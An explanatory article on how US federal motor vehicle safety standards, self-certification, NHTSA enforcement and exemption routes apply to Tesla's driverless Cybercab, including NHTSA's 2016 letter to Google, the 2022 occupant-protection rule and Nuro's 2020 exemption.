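# Tesla's Cybercab and the exemption rules of the US federal vehicle safety standards

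## How a new car becomes legal to sell in the United States

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla designed as a driverless taxi. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small number of them in Austin, Texas. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Federal safety standards for passenger cars include requirements for such equipment, but Tesla told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes and enforces the standards, that the Cybercab meets every one that applies to it, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page notice NHTSA issued when it opened an investigation on 3 September. Tesla holds no exemption. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Tesla argues that it needs none, and an exemption would have limited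 how many cars it could build. Tesla's detailed reasoning is not public. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of the company's answers to NHTSA contains no information.

Tesla could put the Cybercab on the road without first seeking approval because US law makes manufacturers responsible for certifying their own new cars.

### What a safety standard contains

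Congress set up the system in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), now chapter 301 of title 49 of the United States Code. The Act gives its powers to the Secretary of Transportation, and NHTSA, an agency within the Secretary's department, exercises them. NHTSA's main rules under the Act are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are numbered and appear in Part 571 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. No. 108 covers lamps, for instance, and No. 111 covers mirrors and rear visibility.

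Section 30102 of the U.S. Code defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. It defines a motor vehicle as one "driven or drawn by mechanical power" and made primarily for public roads. This definition does not require a human driver, so a robotaxi is a motor vehicle and its maker has the same duties as any other carmaker.

Section 30111 of the Act, reproduced in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2008), requires each standard to be practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. The system needs objective terms to work because a manufacturer has to be able to check its own car and get the same result NHTSA would.

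A typical FMVSS has a few short opening paragraphs followed by three main parts. The application clause lists the types of vehicle the standard covers, such as passenger cars, trucks or buses, sometimes with a weight limit. The requirement states what the vehicle must have or do. The test procedure sets out how NHTSA will measure this, including details such as speed, load and, for brakes, the force applied to the pedal. Each paragraph has a number beginning with S, so lawyers and engineers can cite it precisely, as in "S5.1.1 of No. 101".

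Any of these parts can cause problems for a driverless car. The car may lack equipment that the requirement describes. It may have that equipment, or something that does the same job, but be impossible to test as written because the procedure assumes a person at the controls. Or its maker may accept that it is a passenger car but argue that the standard does not apply to it because NHTSA wrote the standard with human-driven cars in mind. The application clause is an obstacle to this last argument, known as the inapplicability argument, because in many standards the clause simply lists passenger cars.

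When NHTSA prescribes a standard, section 30111 of the Act also requires it to consider whether the standard is reasonable, practicable and appropriate for the type of vehicle concerned. This suggests that objections to a poor fit should be raised during rulemaking, but it does not settle how to interpret an old standard when a new kind of car appears. Rulemaking is slow, and even a finished standard normally takes effect only after 180 days to a year. NHTSA is now revising several standards for automated vehicles, and when it announced its Cybercab investigation, it stated that the existing standards "remain in force" until it finishes the revisions.

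### The maker certifies its own car

The basic ban is in section 30112 of the U.S. Code. No one may manufacture for sale, sell, offer for sale, import or introduce into interstate commerce a new motor vehicle unless it both complies with the applicable standards and is covered by a certification.

The ban covers more than sales, so a company that never sells a car can still break it by introducing the car into interstate commerce. This matters for a robotaxi like the Cybercab, which Tesla runs as a service and which was not yet on sale when the service began, as WardsAuto noted. The Act defines interstate commerce as commerce between places in different states, or between two places in one state by way of another. On paper, this leaves a small gap, because a firm that built and ran its cars inside a single state might try to argue that it had not introduced them into interstate commerce.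 However, Tesla did certify the Cybercab, and NHTSA quoted the ban when it demanded the company's reasons. Neither has publicly treated the car as falling outside the ban.

Section 30115 of the U.S. Code requires the manufacturer to certify to the distributor or dealer, at delivery, that the vehicle complies with the applicable standards, and to show this with a label or tag permanently fixed to the vehicle. Part 567 of the federal regulations specifies what the label must say, chiefly that the vehicle conforms to all applicable FMVSS in effect on the date of manufacture. The manufacturer makes this declaration without government approval. NHTSA explained in the Federal Register (2012) that the label is the manufacturer's certification.

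The US system, called self-certification, differs greatly from the European Union's. In the EU, a national authority must approve a vehicle type, based on tests and documents, before the maker can sell cars of that type. The maker then issues a certificate for each car stating that it matches the approved type.

An American manufacturer chooses how to become confident that a car complies. It may run the test in the standard, or rely on calculation or computer simulation. In its *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026), a binding demand for answers under oath, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had used engineering analyses, physical tests, simulations or other means for each standard. A manufacturer that skips the official test risks NHTSA running it later and getting a different result.

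Under section 30115, a person may not issue a certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", that person has reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. The ban in section 30112 has a matching defence for anyone who can prove that, despite reasonable care, they had no reason to know that the vehicle failed a standard. This defence fits a hidden manufacturing fault quite well. It fits a disputed reading of a standard less well, because the maker then knows every relevant fact about the car and has made a judgment about the law. The statute does not specify whether a careful but mistaken judgment counts, and the defence would surely weaken for cars built after NHTSA had told the maker why it thought they failed.

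The ban, the certification duty and the label all use the word "applicable", so a manufacturer can truthfully certify a car that does not meet a particular FMVSS if that FMVSS does not apply to the car. The manufacturer first decides in private whether a standard applies, and NHTSA sees the reasoning only if the agency asks.

There are lawful ways to put an uncertified or noncomplying car on the road. NHTSA can grant exemptions, some temporary and some for purposes such as research and demonstrations. Since 2015 the ban has also had an exception for manufacturers that had distributed certified vehicles in the United States before December of that year. They may put a vehicle on the road "solely for purposes of testing or evaluation" if they agree not to sell it afterwards. Paid public rides are hard to reconcile with the word "solely", and a company that wants to run a commercial service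 at scale needs either a valid certificate or an exemption.

### What NHTSA can do when it doubts a certificate

No official checks the certificate beforehand, so all enforcement comes afterwards, and NHTSA has to start it. The agency can test a car itself or open an Audit Query, an investigation into how a manufacturer met its legal duties. Section 30166 of the U.S. Code lets NHTSA officers inspect a manufacturer's records. With written notice and at reasonable times, they may also enter premises where the manufacturer builds vehicles or holds them for introduction into commerce.

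The same section also allows NHTSA to require any person, by general or special order, to answer specific questions, under oath if it wishes. The agency can also hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), its Chief Counsel issues the orders that recipients must answer under oath. If a company refuses, the government can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under the order to Tesla, an incomplete or untruthful answer could cost up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of daily violations, and falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison.

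If NHTSA initially decides from the evidence that a vehicle does not comply, section 30118 of the U.S. Code requires the agency to notify the manufacturer immediately, share the information behind the decision with the company and publish a notice. Before making a final decision, the agency must let the manufacturer and any other interested person, such as a competitor or safety group, present information, views and arguments.

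At this stage, section 30118 lets a manufacturer accused of a safety defect argue that the defect does not affect safety, but one accused of failing to meet a standard can argue only that it complied. A maker of driverless cars therefore cannot defeat a finding of noncompliance by showing that a missing mirror endangers nobody. It can apply separately for relief on the ground that the noncompliance is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety", and NHTSA decides after public notice and comment. That relief covers the duties in section 30118, chiefly to notify owners and fix the fault. The ban in section 30112 still applies, so the maker could not rely on the relief to keep building the same car.

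If NHTSA makes a final decision that a vehicle does not comply with a standard, it orders a recall. The manufacturer must notify owners, purchasers and dealers, describe the noncompliance and the risk, and remedy it without charge. A manufacturer must also do this without an order once it decides in good faith that a vehicle fails a standard. If the manufacturer owns the fleet, most of the notices would go to the manufacturer itself, and the main burden would be the remedy. If an order is disputed in court, NHTSA can meanwhile require a provisional notice under section 30121 of the U.S. Code, which tells owners what the agency has decided and that the manufacturer is contesting it.

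Manufacturers can also face civil penalties, and section 30165 of the U.S. Code treats each vehicle as a separate violation. The current maximums, listed in eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026), are $27,874 per violation and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. NHTSA put the number of Cybercabs at about 1,000 when it opened its investigation. At one violation per car, the maximum for that fleet would be roughly $27.9 million. A related series reaches its maximum at about 5,000 cars, and further cars don't increase the penalty. A company that built a million cars would therefore face at most about $139 per car. Axios described Tesla's plans for the Cybercab in terms of millions, and at that scale fines alone would be a weak deterrent.

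A court order is a stronger remedy. Section 30163 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General sue to stop any violation of the chapter, including the introduction of noncomplying vehicles into commerce. Where practicable, the manufacturer should first receive notice, a chance to give its views and, unless the violation was knowing and willful, a reasonable opportunity to comply. The court can act even if the manufacturer was not notified. Under these provisions, an NHTSA investigation does not by itself suspend the manufacturer's certificate, which remains in effect until a court intervenes or the manufacturer gives way. A manufacturer with a debatable reading of the standards can therefore operate while the agency investigates, but it risks a recall and penalties that grow with each car up to the limit.

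### Compliance, safe driving and permission to operate

A valid certificate settles only whether the vehicle meets the FMVSS. That is a federal matter almost entirely. Where a federal standard is in effect, section 30103 of the Act allows a state to keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. Texas could not excuse a car from the federal mirror requirement, and it could not impose a stricter one on the cars that people buy there. (A state may demand more of vehicles that it obtains for its own use.)

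No FMVSS sets a minimum level of driving performance for an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver. A robotaxi could therefore comply with every standard and still run red lights. NHTSA would address that mainly through its power over defects, which covers any defect in a vehicle's performance that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. It already uses this power on driving software. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), for example, it demanded information from Tesla about allegations that cars using Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software, had made maneuvers that may break traffic law. Such a case needs evidence of how the cars behave on the road, whereas a case about a missing mirror needs little more than the standard and the car. Injured people can also sue, since compliance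 with a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law.

Permission to run the taxi service comes mainly from the states, which control traffic law, registration and insurance. Torque News pointed out that a company testing robotaxis in California deals with the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, and that Arizona and Texas each have their own rules. The federal government also regulates some operations. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), NHTSA handles vehicle design and safety standards, while the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration handles the operation of commercial motor vehicles. A state's approval of a robotaxi service does not affect whether the car meets the FMVSS.

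Some members of Congress want to change these rules through the SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced in February 2026. The bill would establish safety standards for automated vehicles, override state laws on them and allow cars without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Congress did not enact versions from 2017 and 2021, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. In June 2026 Holland & Knight still called the act the leading bill on automated vehicles, but by then the House committee responsible for vehicle safety had passed part of its transport legislation without any major provisions on them.

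## What the standards require that a car without driver controls lacks

No federal standard expressly requires a car to have a steering wheel, though people often say that US law does. NHTSA (2016) confirmed this in a letter to Google, which was then developing a car without driver controls, writing that a steering wheel is "not expressly required by any FMVSS". NHTSA changed some of the standards in 2022 but did not add such a requirement.

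Even so, several provisions are written for a car with a steering wheel. One on turn signals refers to the wheel's rotation. The tests for electronic stability control, in Standard No. 126, measure the "steering wheel angle", and NHTSA agreed with Google that a maker cannot certify a car without a wheel to those test provisions. By contrast, the standards explicitly require a passenger car to have a foot control for its brakes and at least two mirrors.

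How much trouble a provision causes for a driverless car depends on its wording. Some provisions name a physical part, while others describe what a "driver" must be able to see, reach or do. A few apply only if the maker chooses to fit a particular part. The turn-signal rule combines these types in a single paragraph.

### Parts that the standards name

eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* has the plainest wording. Paragraph S5.3.1 requires the service brakes, the main brakes that stop the car, to "be activated by means of a foot control". The parking brake must have its own hand or foot control.

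A car can stop well within the required distance and still fail this paragraph. The main stopping test starts at 100 km/h on dry and nearly level pavement, with the transmission in neutral. The car makes six stops fully loaded and six lightly loaded, and in each condition at least one stop must be no longer than 70 meters. For a car too slow to reach 100 km/h, the limit in meters is 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the test speed in km/h. (At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60, the same 70 meters.)

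A driverless car that braked on its computer's command and stopped in 50 meters every time would beat the limit by 20 meters. It would still need a brake pedal to comply, because S5.3.1 is a separate equipment requirement and the standard makes no exception for cars that stop in a shorter distance.

The test procedure also depends on the pedal. Stopping distance is defined as starting from "the point of application of force to the brake control", so a car without a brake control has no defined point from which to measure. The force on the pedal must stay between 65 and 500 newtons. Under paragraph S6.5.1, the car must meet the performance requirements "solely by use of the service brake control". In one test, for cars without antilock brakes, a mechanical actuator may press the pedal instead of a driver, but the car must still have a pedal.

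Electric cars face a further difficulty with regenerative braking, which slows the car by using the motor to recharge the battery. It counts as part of the service brake system only if, among other conditions, applying the service brake control activates it automatically.

NHTSA established the brake standard in 1995, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Hydraulic Brake Systems; Passenger Car Brake Systems*. It applies to passenger cars, which Part 571 defines as designed to carry ten people or fewer, with no mention of a driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to limit the standard's foot-control requirement to vehicles with manual driving controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

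The eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility* requires each passenger car to have "an inside rearview mirror of unit magnification", meaning one that shows objects at their natural size. The car must also have an outside mirror of the same kind on the driver's side. A mirror on the passenger's side is required only if the inside mirror does not give the required view.

A camera would not count as a mirror, even if it collected the same information. The standard requires an ordinary mirror to reflect at least 35 percent of the light that falls on it, and it defines convex mirrors by the curve of their surface. These provisions would make little sense if "mirror" meant any device that provides a view to the rear.

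The standard also specifies what the driver must be able to see in the mirrors. The inside mirror must cover an angle of at least 20 degrees, measured from the driver's eye position, and show the road from no more than 61 meters behind the car to the horizon. The outside mirror must "provide the driver a view" of a strip of road that starts 10.7 meters behind the driver's eyes. A car with no driver's seat lacks the mirrors and also the driver's eye position needed to test them.

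Since May 2018 new passenger cars have also had to display a rearview image, usually from a reversing camera, within two seconds of the start of a backing maneuver. The definition requires a "visual image" provided "to the vehicle operator". A driverless car probably has cameras that cover the area behind it, but sending their data to a computer is different from displaying an image.

Paragraph S9.1.1 of Standard No. 108, which covers lamps, requires the unit that operates the turn signals to cancel itself "by steering wheel rotation" and to have a "manually operated control" that can cancel the signal. A car with neither a steering wheel nor a signal lever has trouble meeting either requirement. Paragraph S9.4, as NHTSA quoted it to Google, also requires a means of switching between low and high beams by a simple movement of "the driver's hand or foot".

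### Provisions written around a driver

All the standards use the same definition of "driver". NHTSA's *§ 571.3 Definitions* (2022) defines the driver as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system", and *571.3 Definitions*, a copy from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, still has the same wording. The steering control system is the "manually operated driving control used to control the vehicle heading" and its trim.

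In a car without a steering control, nobody fits the definition of a driver, so a requirement that something be visible to the driver has no obvious meaning. A maker could conclude that the requirement does not apply. NHTSA could equally conclude that the car fails the requirement, or that the computer counts as the driver.

Several standards require displays or warning lights that the driver can see. Standard No. 102, as NHTSA quoted it in 2016, requires a car whose transmission has a park position to display the gear positions, and the one selected, "in view of the driver". Standard No. 135 requires a brake warning light "in front of and in clear view of the driver", and the standards on stability control and tire pressure have similar rules for their warning lights.

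Standard No. 104, on windshield wipers, uses a line through the center of the driver's seat to help determine which part of the glass the wipers must clear. NHTSA told Google that Google could not certify its car to this provision as written, and that a future rulemaking might consider whether a car that no human can drive needs wipers at all. Google did not ask about Standard No. 103, on defrosting and defogging the windshield. NHTSA proposed changes to both standards in 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

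Standard No. 124 covers the accelerator. Its 2016 wording requires the throttle to return to idle when "the driver removes the opposing actuating force", that is, releases the pedal. The passages that NHTSA quoted do not explicitly require a pedal, but their wording implies that the car has one. They also define the throttle as a component of the "fuel metering device", a description that suits electric cars poorly, with or without a driver.

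### Parts that a maker may leave out

Standard No. 101 covers the location, labeling, color and lighting of controls, warning lights ("telltales") and gauges ("indicators"). According to eCFR's *Standard No. 101; Controls and displays*, the requirements apply to a car "fitted with" an item in the standard's two tables. The driver of such a car must be able to operate the control or see the telltale, and most labels must appear upright to the driver.

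The standard defines a control as "the hand-operated part of a device" that lets the driver change how the vehicle works. Under that wording, a car with none of the listed hand-operated parts has no controls for the standard to regulate. Standard No. 101 itself therefore allows the maker to leave those parts out, while the brake and mirror rules require certain parts to be present.

The condition is of limited help, however, because other standards require some of the listed equipment. For example, Standard No. 135 requires the brake warning light. Standard No. 101 then governs where that light goes and how it looks, which again raises the question of who counts as the driver.

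### How NHTSA answered Google in 2016

Google's request covered nearly all of these problems. In November 2015 Chris Urmson, who led its self-driving car project, asked NHTSA how the company could certify a car that a computer would always drive. Google wanted to leave out the controls partly for safety, because a passenger who grabbed a wheel or pressed a pedal might override a better decision by the computer.

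Google offered three ways to read the standards. NHTSA could treat "driver" as meaningless for this car, so provisions mentioning a driver would not apply. It could treat the self-driving system as the driver. Or it could treat the left front seat as the driver's position, even though the person there could not drive.

In its February 2016 reply, NHTSA treated the self-driving system as the driver. It reasoned that, because no occupant could drive the car, the driver was better identified as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". The left front seat served only as a reference point, for instance to determine which side of the car was the driver's side.

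This choice resolved the rule on the driver's seat, because Standard No. 207 requires a seat for the driver and a computer does not need one. It only partly resolved the rule on hazard lights. Standard No. 108 requires them to have a "driver controlled device", which NHTSA had read as a ban on automatic flashing. NHTSA now accepted that the system could be the driver controlling the device, but it had no way to verify that the car complied.

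For most other provisions, too, NHTSA did more than identify the driver. It also asked whether it had a way to check that the system met a requirement designed for a person, and usually it had none. It accepted that controls could be "operable by" the system and that the view to the rear could go to the system's sensors, but it had no test for either. Because it could not tell whether the car met these requirements, NHTSA would not interpret it as compliant, but it did not find that the car failed them.

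NHTSA refused more firmly on the foot brake. Google had asked it to treat S5.3.1, which requires a foot control for the brakes, as inapplicable because the system would control all braking. NHTSA accepted that the system could be the driver and noted Google's assertion that the car would stop as the standard required, but held that neither point could overcome the paragraph's "plain language." The foot control is a physical part, which the car would still lack even if a computer counted as its driver.

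NHTSA also said it could not read the words more generously, because an interpretation can only clarify an existing rule. It cannot make a substantive change or contradict clear wording, even if the agency thinks the result would be good policy. Changing the rule requires a rulemaking, with public notice and comment. NHTSA suggested that Google could petition for an exemption until then.

Standard No. 114, which aims to prevent cars from rolling away, requires that the service brake "be depressed" before the transmission can be shifted out of park. NHTSA agreed that this wording did not necessarily require a human foot, so a computer could apply the brake, but the agency still wanted more information and a new test procedure.

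Google explained that its turn signal would cancel itself according to the position of the steering rack, the mechanism that turns the front wheels. In an ordinary car, the rack and the steering wheel move together. NHTSA agreed that this appeared to match what it would have intended if cars without steering wheels had existed when it wrote the rule, but it refused the request because S9.1.1 also requires a manually operated control. It refused the request on the headlamp switch for a similar reason, but noted that another paragraph allows semi-automatic beam switching and that Google had not asked about it.

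| Provision | Requirement | NHTSA's answer to Google in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| No. 207, S4.1 | A seat for the driver | The system needs no seat |
| No. 110, S4.3 | Tire information on the pillar behind the driver's door | The left-hand pillar is acceptable |
| No. 135, S5.1.2 | A brake-wear warning to the driver, or a way to check wear visually | Google should be able to certify using the visual check |
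| No. 101, S5.1.1 | Controls that the driver can operate | The system is the driver, but NHTSA has no test |
| No. 111, S5 | Mirrors and a rearview image | The system may receive the information, but NHTSA has no test |
| No. 126, S7 | Tests using steering wheel angle | Google cannot certify without a wheel |
| No. 108, S9.1.1 | A manual control to cancel the turn signal | Refused on the wording |
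| No. 135, S5.3.1 | A foot control for the service brakes | Refused on the wording |

NHTSA's answer on mirrors is surprisingly mild compared with its answer on the brake pedal, since "shall have an inside rearview mirror" specifies a part just as clearly as "foot control" does. Google's question focused on who should receive the view, and NHTSA mostly answered that question without discussing whether a car with no mirrors meets the requirement to have them. Reading the letter as permission to leave them out would be risky, particularly since NHTSA stated that Standard No. 111 would need amendment to clarify how such a car could comply.

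NHTSA did not adopt Google's proposal to treat provisions about a driver as generally inapplicable. It wrote that some requirements might prove unnecessary for a particular design, but that Google had not yet shown this. In several footnotes, it also invited Google to reconsider its belief that passengers would never need a pedal, a steering wheel or the other missing equipment.

In the letter, NHTSA accepted that a computer could legally be a driver. Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, called this significant but added that manufacturers still had to prove that their vehicles met the federal standards, according to a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016). The letter is a limited precedent because NHTSA confined it to the facts that Google had described and reserved the right to change its answers if new facts emerged.

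### What the 2022 rule changed and what it left alone

NHTSA has amended one group of standards, the 200 series, to account for cars without driver controls. This series covers the protection of people inside a car during a crash. NHTSA published the final rule, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, in March 2022, and it took effect that September.

The main change is that the standards no longer assume the left front seat is for a driver. They now define a driver's seat as one with immediate access to manually operated driving controls. A left front seat without such access is a passenger seat, and its occupant must get the crash protection already required for the right front passenger. The special requirements for a driver's seat apply only to cars that have one.

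Two standards do not apply to a car with no steering wheel or column, as NHTSA explained when it proposed the rule. No. 203 protects the driver from hitting the steering control in a crash, and No. 204 limits how far that control may move backward. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save manufacturers about $995 per vehicle, mainly because they could omit manual steering controls.

The rule kept the requirements for a brake pedal and mirrors, which are in the 100 series of standards. That series is mostly about avoiding crashes, and NHTSA left it for later. The agency warned that further changes, including to the 100 series, "would likely be necessary" before a maker could build and sell a car without manual controls, unless it obtained an exemption. General Motors had predicted in its comments that the rule would reduce but not eliminate the need for interpretations and exemptions.

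NHTSA also did not change the requirements for most warning lights, apart from the one that shows when a passenger air bag is off. It limited the rule to cars with conventional forward-facing front seats because it was still researching how to protect people who face sideways or backward.

NHTSA also deliberately left the definition of "driver" unchanged. The term appears throughout the standards, so changing it would require research beyond the crash rules, which could work without the change. NHTSA thought it might be better to revisit the question when it defined the ADS itself. Its review of possible approaches had also favored keeping the existing definition.

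Some commenters wanted the definition to specify a "human" driver. NHTSA replied that the word was superfluous because the definition already refers to an occupant. This reply is hard to reconcile with the Google letter, in which the agency had treated a computer as the driver under the same definition.

The rule did change the meaning of "steering wheel". Throughout Part 571, the term now means the same as "steering control system", so it includes controls that are not round, such as an aircraft-style yoke. It still means something that a person operates by hand. The new definition therefore applies to the turn-signal rule in Standard No. 108, and it seems to make Google's comparison with the steering rack harder to use.

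In this rulemaking, Tesla asked NHTSA to consider manual controls that "may be removable", controls that the car locks while the ADS drives, and portable controls such as phones or tablets. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted the definition of a driver's seat to refer to controls "permanently attached to the vehicle in a fixed location". NHTSA adopted neither suggestion. It replied that the definition was meant for traditional controls, and that referring to permanent attachment could cause confusion about controls that fold away.

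The definition therefore depends on whether the controls are positioned so that an occupant can use them. It does not specify how to classify a car whose maker attaches a steering wheel for some trips and removes it for others. NHTSA raised this possibility with Tesla in its September 2026 order about the Cybercab.

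## The exemption routes and the first driverless applicants, to 2024

A manufacturer can legally operate a car without a brake pedal or mirrors if the car qualifies for one of a few exceptions to the ban on noncomplying vehicles. The exceptions differ in who may use them, how many vehicles they cover and whether the operator may charge passengers. Only the temporary exemption that NHTSA grants under Part 555 of its regulations suits a commercial robotaxi service well.

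### The Part 555 exemption

NHTSA's power to grant these exemptions comes from section 30113 of the U.S. Code, *General exemptions*. The agency must find that an exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act. It must also find that at least one of four grounds applies:

- Complying with the standard would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
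- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, and would not unreasonably lower that vehicle's safety.
- Complying would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as vehicles without an exemption.

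Only a manufacturer that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its most recent year of production can use the hardship ground. Its exemption may last up to three years, and the section sets no separate cap on the number of exempted vehicles. A manufacturer of any size can use the other grounds, but only for up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12-month period and for up to two years. General Motors (GM), Ford and Tesla are far too large to use the hardship ground. An electric robotaxi suits the low-emission ground, which is also less strict than the equal-safety ground because it allows a reasonable loss of safety.

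The cap applies to vehicles "to be sold in the United States", but NHTSA also counts vehicles that a manufacturer leases out or operates commercially on public roads, including for paid passenger transport. The agency sets out this reading in its *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, issued in 2026. Under a literal reading, the cap would never affect a company that kept its robotaxis and sold only rides.

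The guidance is not binding, so a company could challenge this reading. It would then have trouble using the equal-safety ground, which requires that compliance would prevent the manufacturer from "selling" the vehicle. NHTSA reads that word just as broadly, which lets fleet operators apply. A challenger would do better to rely on the low-emission ground, which does not mention selling.

The roughly 1,000 Cybercabs that NHTSA counted in September 2026 would fit within a single year's cap. Tesla's plans for millions would not.

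An exemption's two- or three-year period limits when a manufacturer may build exempted vehicles. Vehicles built in that period can stay on the road afterwards, subject to the terms of the exemption. A manufacturer that files a complete renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires keeps it until NHTSA decides.

### Demonstrations, testing and inconsequential faults

Section 30114 of the U.S. Code separately lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for "research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing events, show, or display". This demonstration exemption lifts the whole ban in section 30112, whereas a Part 555 exemption covers only named standards. The section lets NHTSA choose the terms and sets no cap, time limit or requirement for public comment.

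For automated vehicles, NHTSA at first used this power only for imports, under Part 591 of its regulations, so a company could not seek an exemption for a driverless shuttle built in the United States. NHTSA opened the program to American-built vehicles in 2025, and the robotaxi company Zoox was among the first to benefit.

The statute does not mention fares. In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA described Part 591 as covering testing and demonstration, in contrast to a Part 555 exemption, which allows commercial deployment. An earlier text of the law now in section 30114 included the word "solely", which the editors who restated the law dropped as unnecessary, suggesting they thought the list of purposes was already exclusive. A company could perhaps charge a fare as part of a genuine demonstration, but an ordinary taxi business would be hard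 to describe as one.

Established manufacturers can also use the testing exception in section 30112 of the U.S. Code, which requires no application and has no limit on numbers or time. To qualify, a manufacturer must have sold certified vehicles and given NHTSA its identification details before the cutoff date of December 2015. GM, Ford and Tesla were all selling certified cars by then, while most robotaxi startups had sold none.

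Under Part 556, a manufacturer can also ask NHTSA to declare a noncompliance inconsequential to safety for vehicles it has already built. Justia's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration February 2020* (2020), a collection of the agency's notices, includes a typical case. GM found that some GMC Terrain vehicles from model years 2010 to 2017 did not fully meet the lighting standard. It filed a noncompliance report in May 2019 and petitioned for relief in June, and NHTSA announced the petition the following February. GM had by then finished building the vehicles, so it needed relief only from the recall duties.

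(Section 30114 also exempts up to 325 replicas of old cars a year from each small manufacturer, which is no help to a robotaxi company.)

| Route | Who may use it | What they must show | Number and duration | Paid rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 555, hardship | Manufacturers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year | Hardship, good-faith efforts to comply, public interest | No separate cap; up to 3 years | Yes, subject to NHTSA's terms |
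| Part 555, other grounds | Any manufacturer | A new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle or equal overall safety; public interest | 2,500 in any 12 months; up to 2 years | Yes, subject to NHTSA's terms |
| Demonstration exemption | At first only importers | Research, demonstration or another listed purpose | No statutory limit; NHTSA sets terms | Not as an ordinary commercial service |
| Testing exception | Manufacturers established in the US market before December 2015 | No application; testing or evaluation only, with no later sale | No limit | Hard to reconcile with "solely" for testing |
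| Part 556 petition | A manufacturer that has found a noncompliance | That it is inconsequential to safety | Relief from recall duties only | Gives no permission to operate |

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed another route through AV STEP, a voluntary program for manufacturers, ADS developers and fleet operators. It later withdrew the proposal, so no company can use the program.

### Nuro's petition from application to label

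Nuro, a startup that makes driverless delivery vehicles, was the first company to obtain a Part 555 exemption for a vehicle with an ADS. It applied on 23 October 2018 for the R2X, a small electric vehicle with no seats, no driver controls and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Nuro planned to keep the vehicles and use them to deliver goods for grocery stores and other merchants.

As a low-speed vehicle, the R2X avoided most of the problems that a driverless passenger car faces. NHTSA created this class in 1998, mainly for vehicles the size of golf carts. It covers four-wheeled vehicles that weigh less than 3,000 pounds fully loaded and have a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour. Apart from a minimum sound standard for electric models built from September 2020, low-speed vehicles had to meet only Standard No. 500, which requires lamps, mirrors, a windshield, a parking brake and a few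 other items. Standard No. 500 does not require driver controls, so Nuro could omit the steering wheel and brake pedal without asking permission.

An application must identify each standard or part of a standard that the manufacturer wants to be exempt from, state how long the exemption should last and explain why it would serve the public interest. The other requirements depend on the ground for the exemption, according to eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*. A company claiming hardship must estimate the cost of modifying each item of equipment and supply three years of accounts. A company applying on the low-emission or equal-safety ground must describe how its vehicle differs from a compliant one and provide any test results showing that the vehicle fails the standard.

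A company that applies for an exemption therefore effectively admits that its vehicle does not comply. It could hardly certify the same vehicle as fully compliant while waiting for an answer.

Nuro applied on the low-emission ground for an exemption from the rules on mirrors, the windshield and the backup camera. According to NHTSA's notice of the petition, Nuro argued that these features were unnecessary in a vehicle without occupants, or even harmful to pedestrians and cyclists.

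NHTSA then publishes a notice in the Federal Register and invites comments. It used to check first that the petition was complete, but it removed that step in a December 2018 final rule amending Part 555 to speed up the process. NHTSA published Nuro's notice on 19 March 2019, about five months after the company applied. NHTSA holds no formal hearing, but anyone may ask in writing to meet an official and discuss a petition.

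The R2X had no seat belts, and Nuro had not asked for an exemption from the rule on them. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, feared a precedent that would let manufacturers decide that a requirement did not apply to them, an issue that also matters for the Cybercab. NHTSA disagreed that Nuro had chosen which rules to follow. The wording of Standard No. 500 requires a belt at each seating position, so a vehicle with no seating positions needs no belts.

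The mirror rule had no such condition. NHTSA agreed with Nuro that mirrors would serve no safety purpose on a vehicle whose computer uses cameras and other sensors, and added that outside mirrors might strike people. But it still granted an exemption, and did not suggest that the lack of a safety purpose made the rule inapplicable. This counts against the argument that a standard stops applying once its purpose disappears, although Nuro had asked for an exemption and did not press that argument.

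NHTSA granted the petition on 11 February 2020, less than 16 months after Nuro applied. To judge safety, it compared the R2X with a hypothetical version that had mirrors, a compliant windshield and a compliant backup camera. Both versions would have the same ADS and neither would carry people, so the equipment was the only relevant difference. NHTSA concluded that the R2X would be at least as safe as the compliant version. It found that the equal-safety ground also applied, although Nuro had relied only on the low-emission ground.

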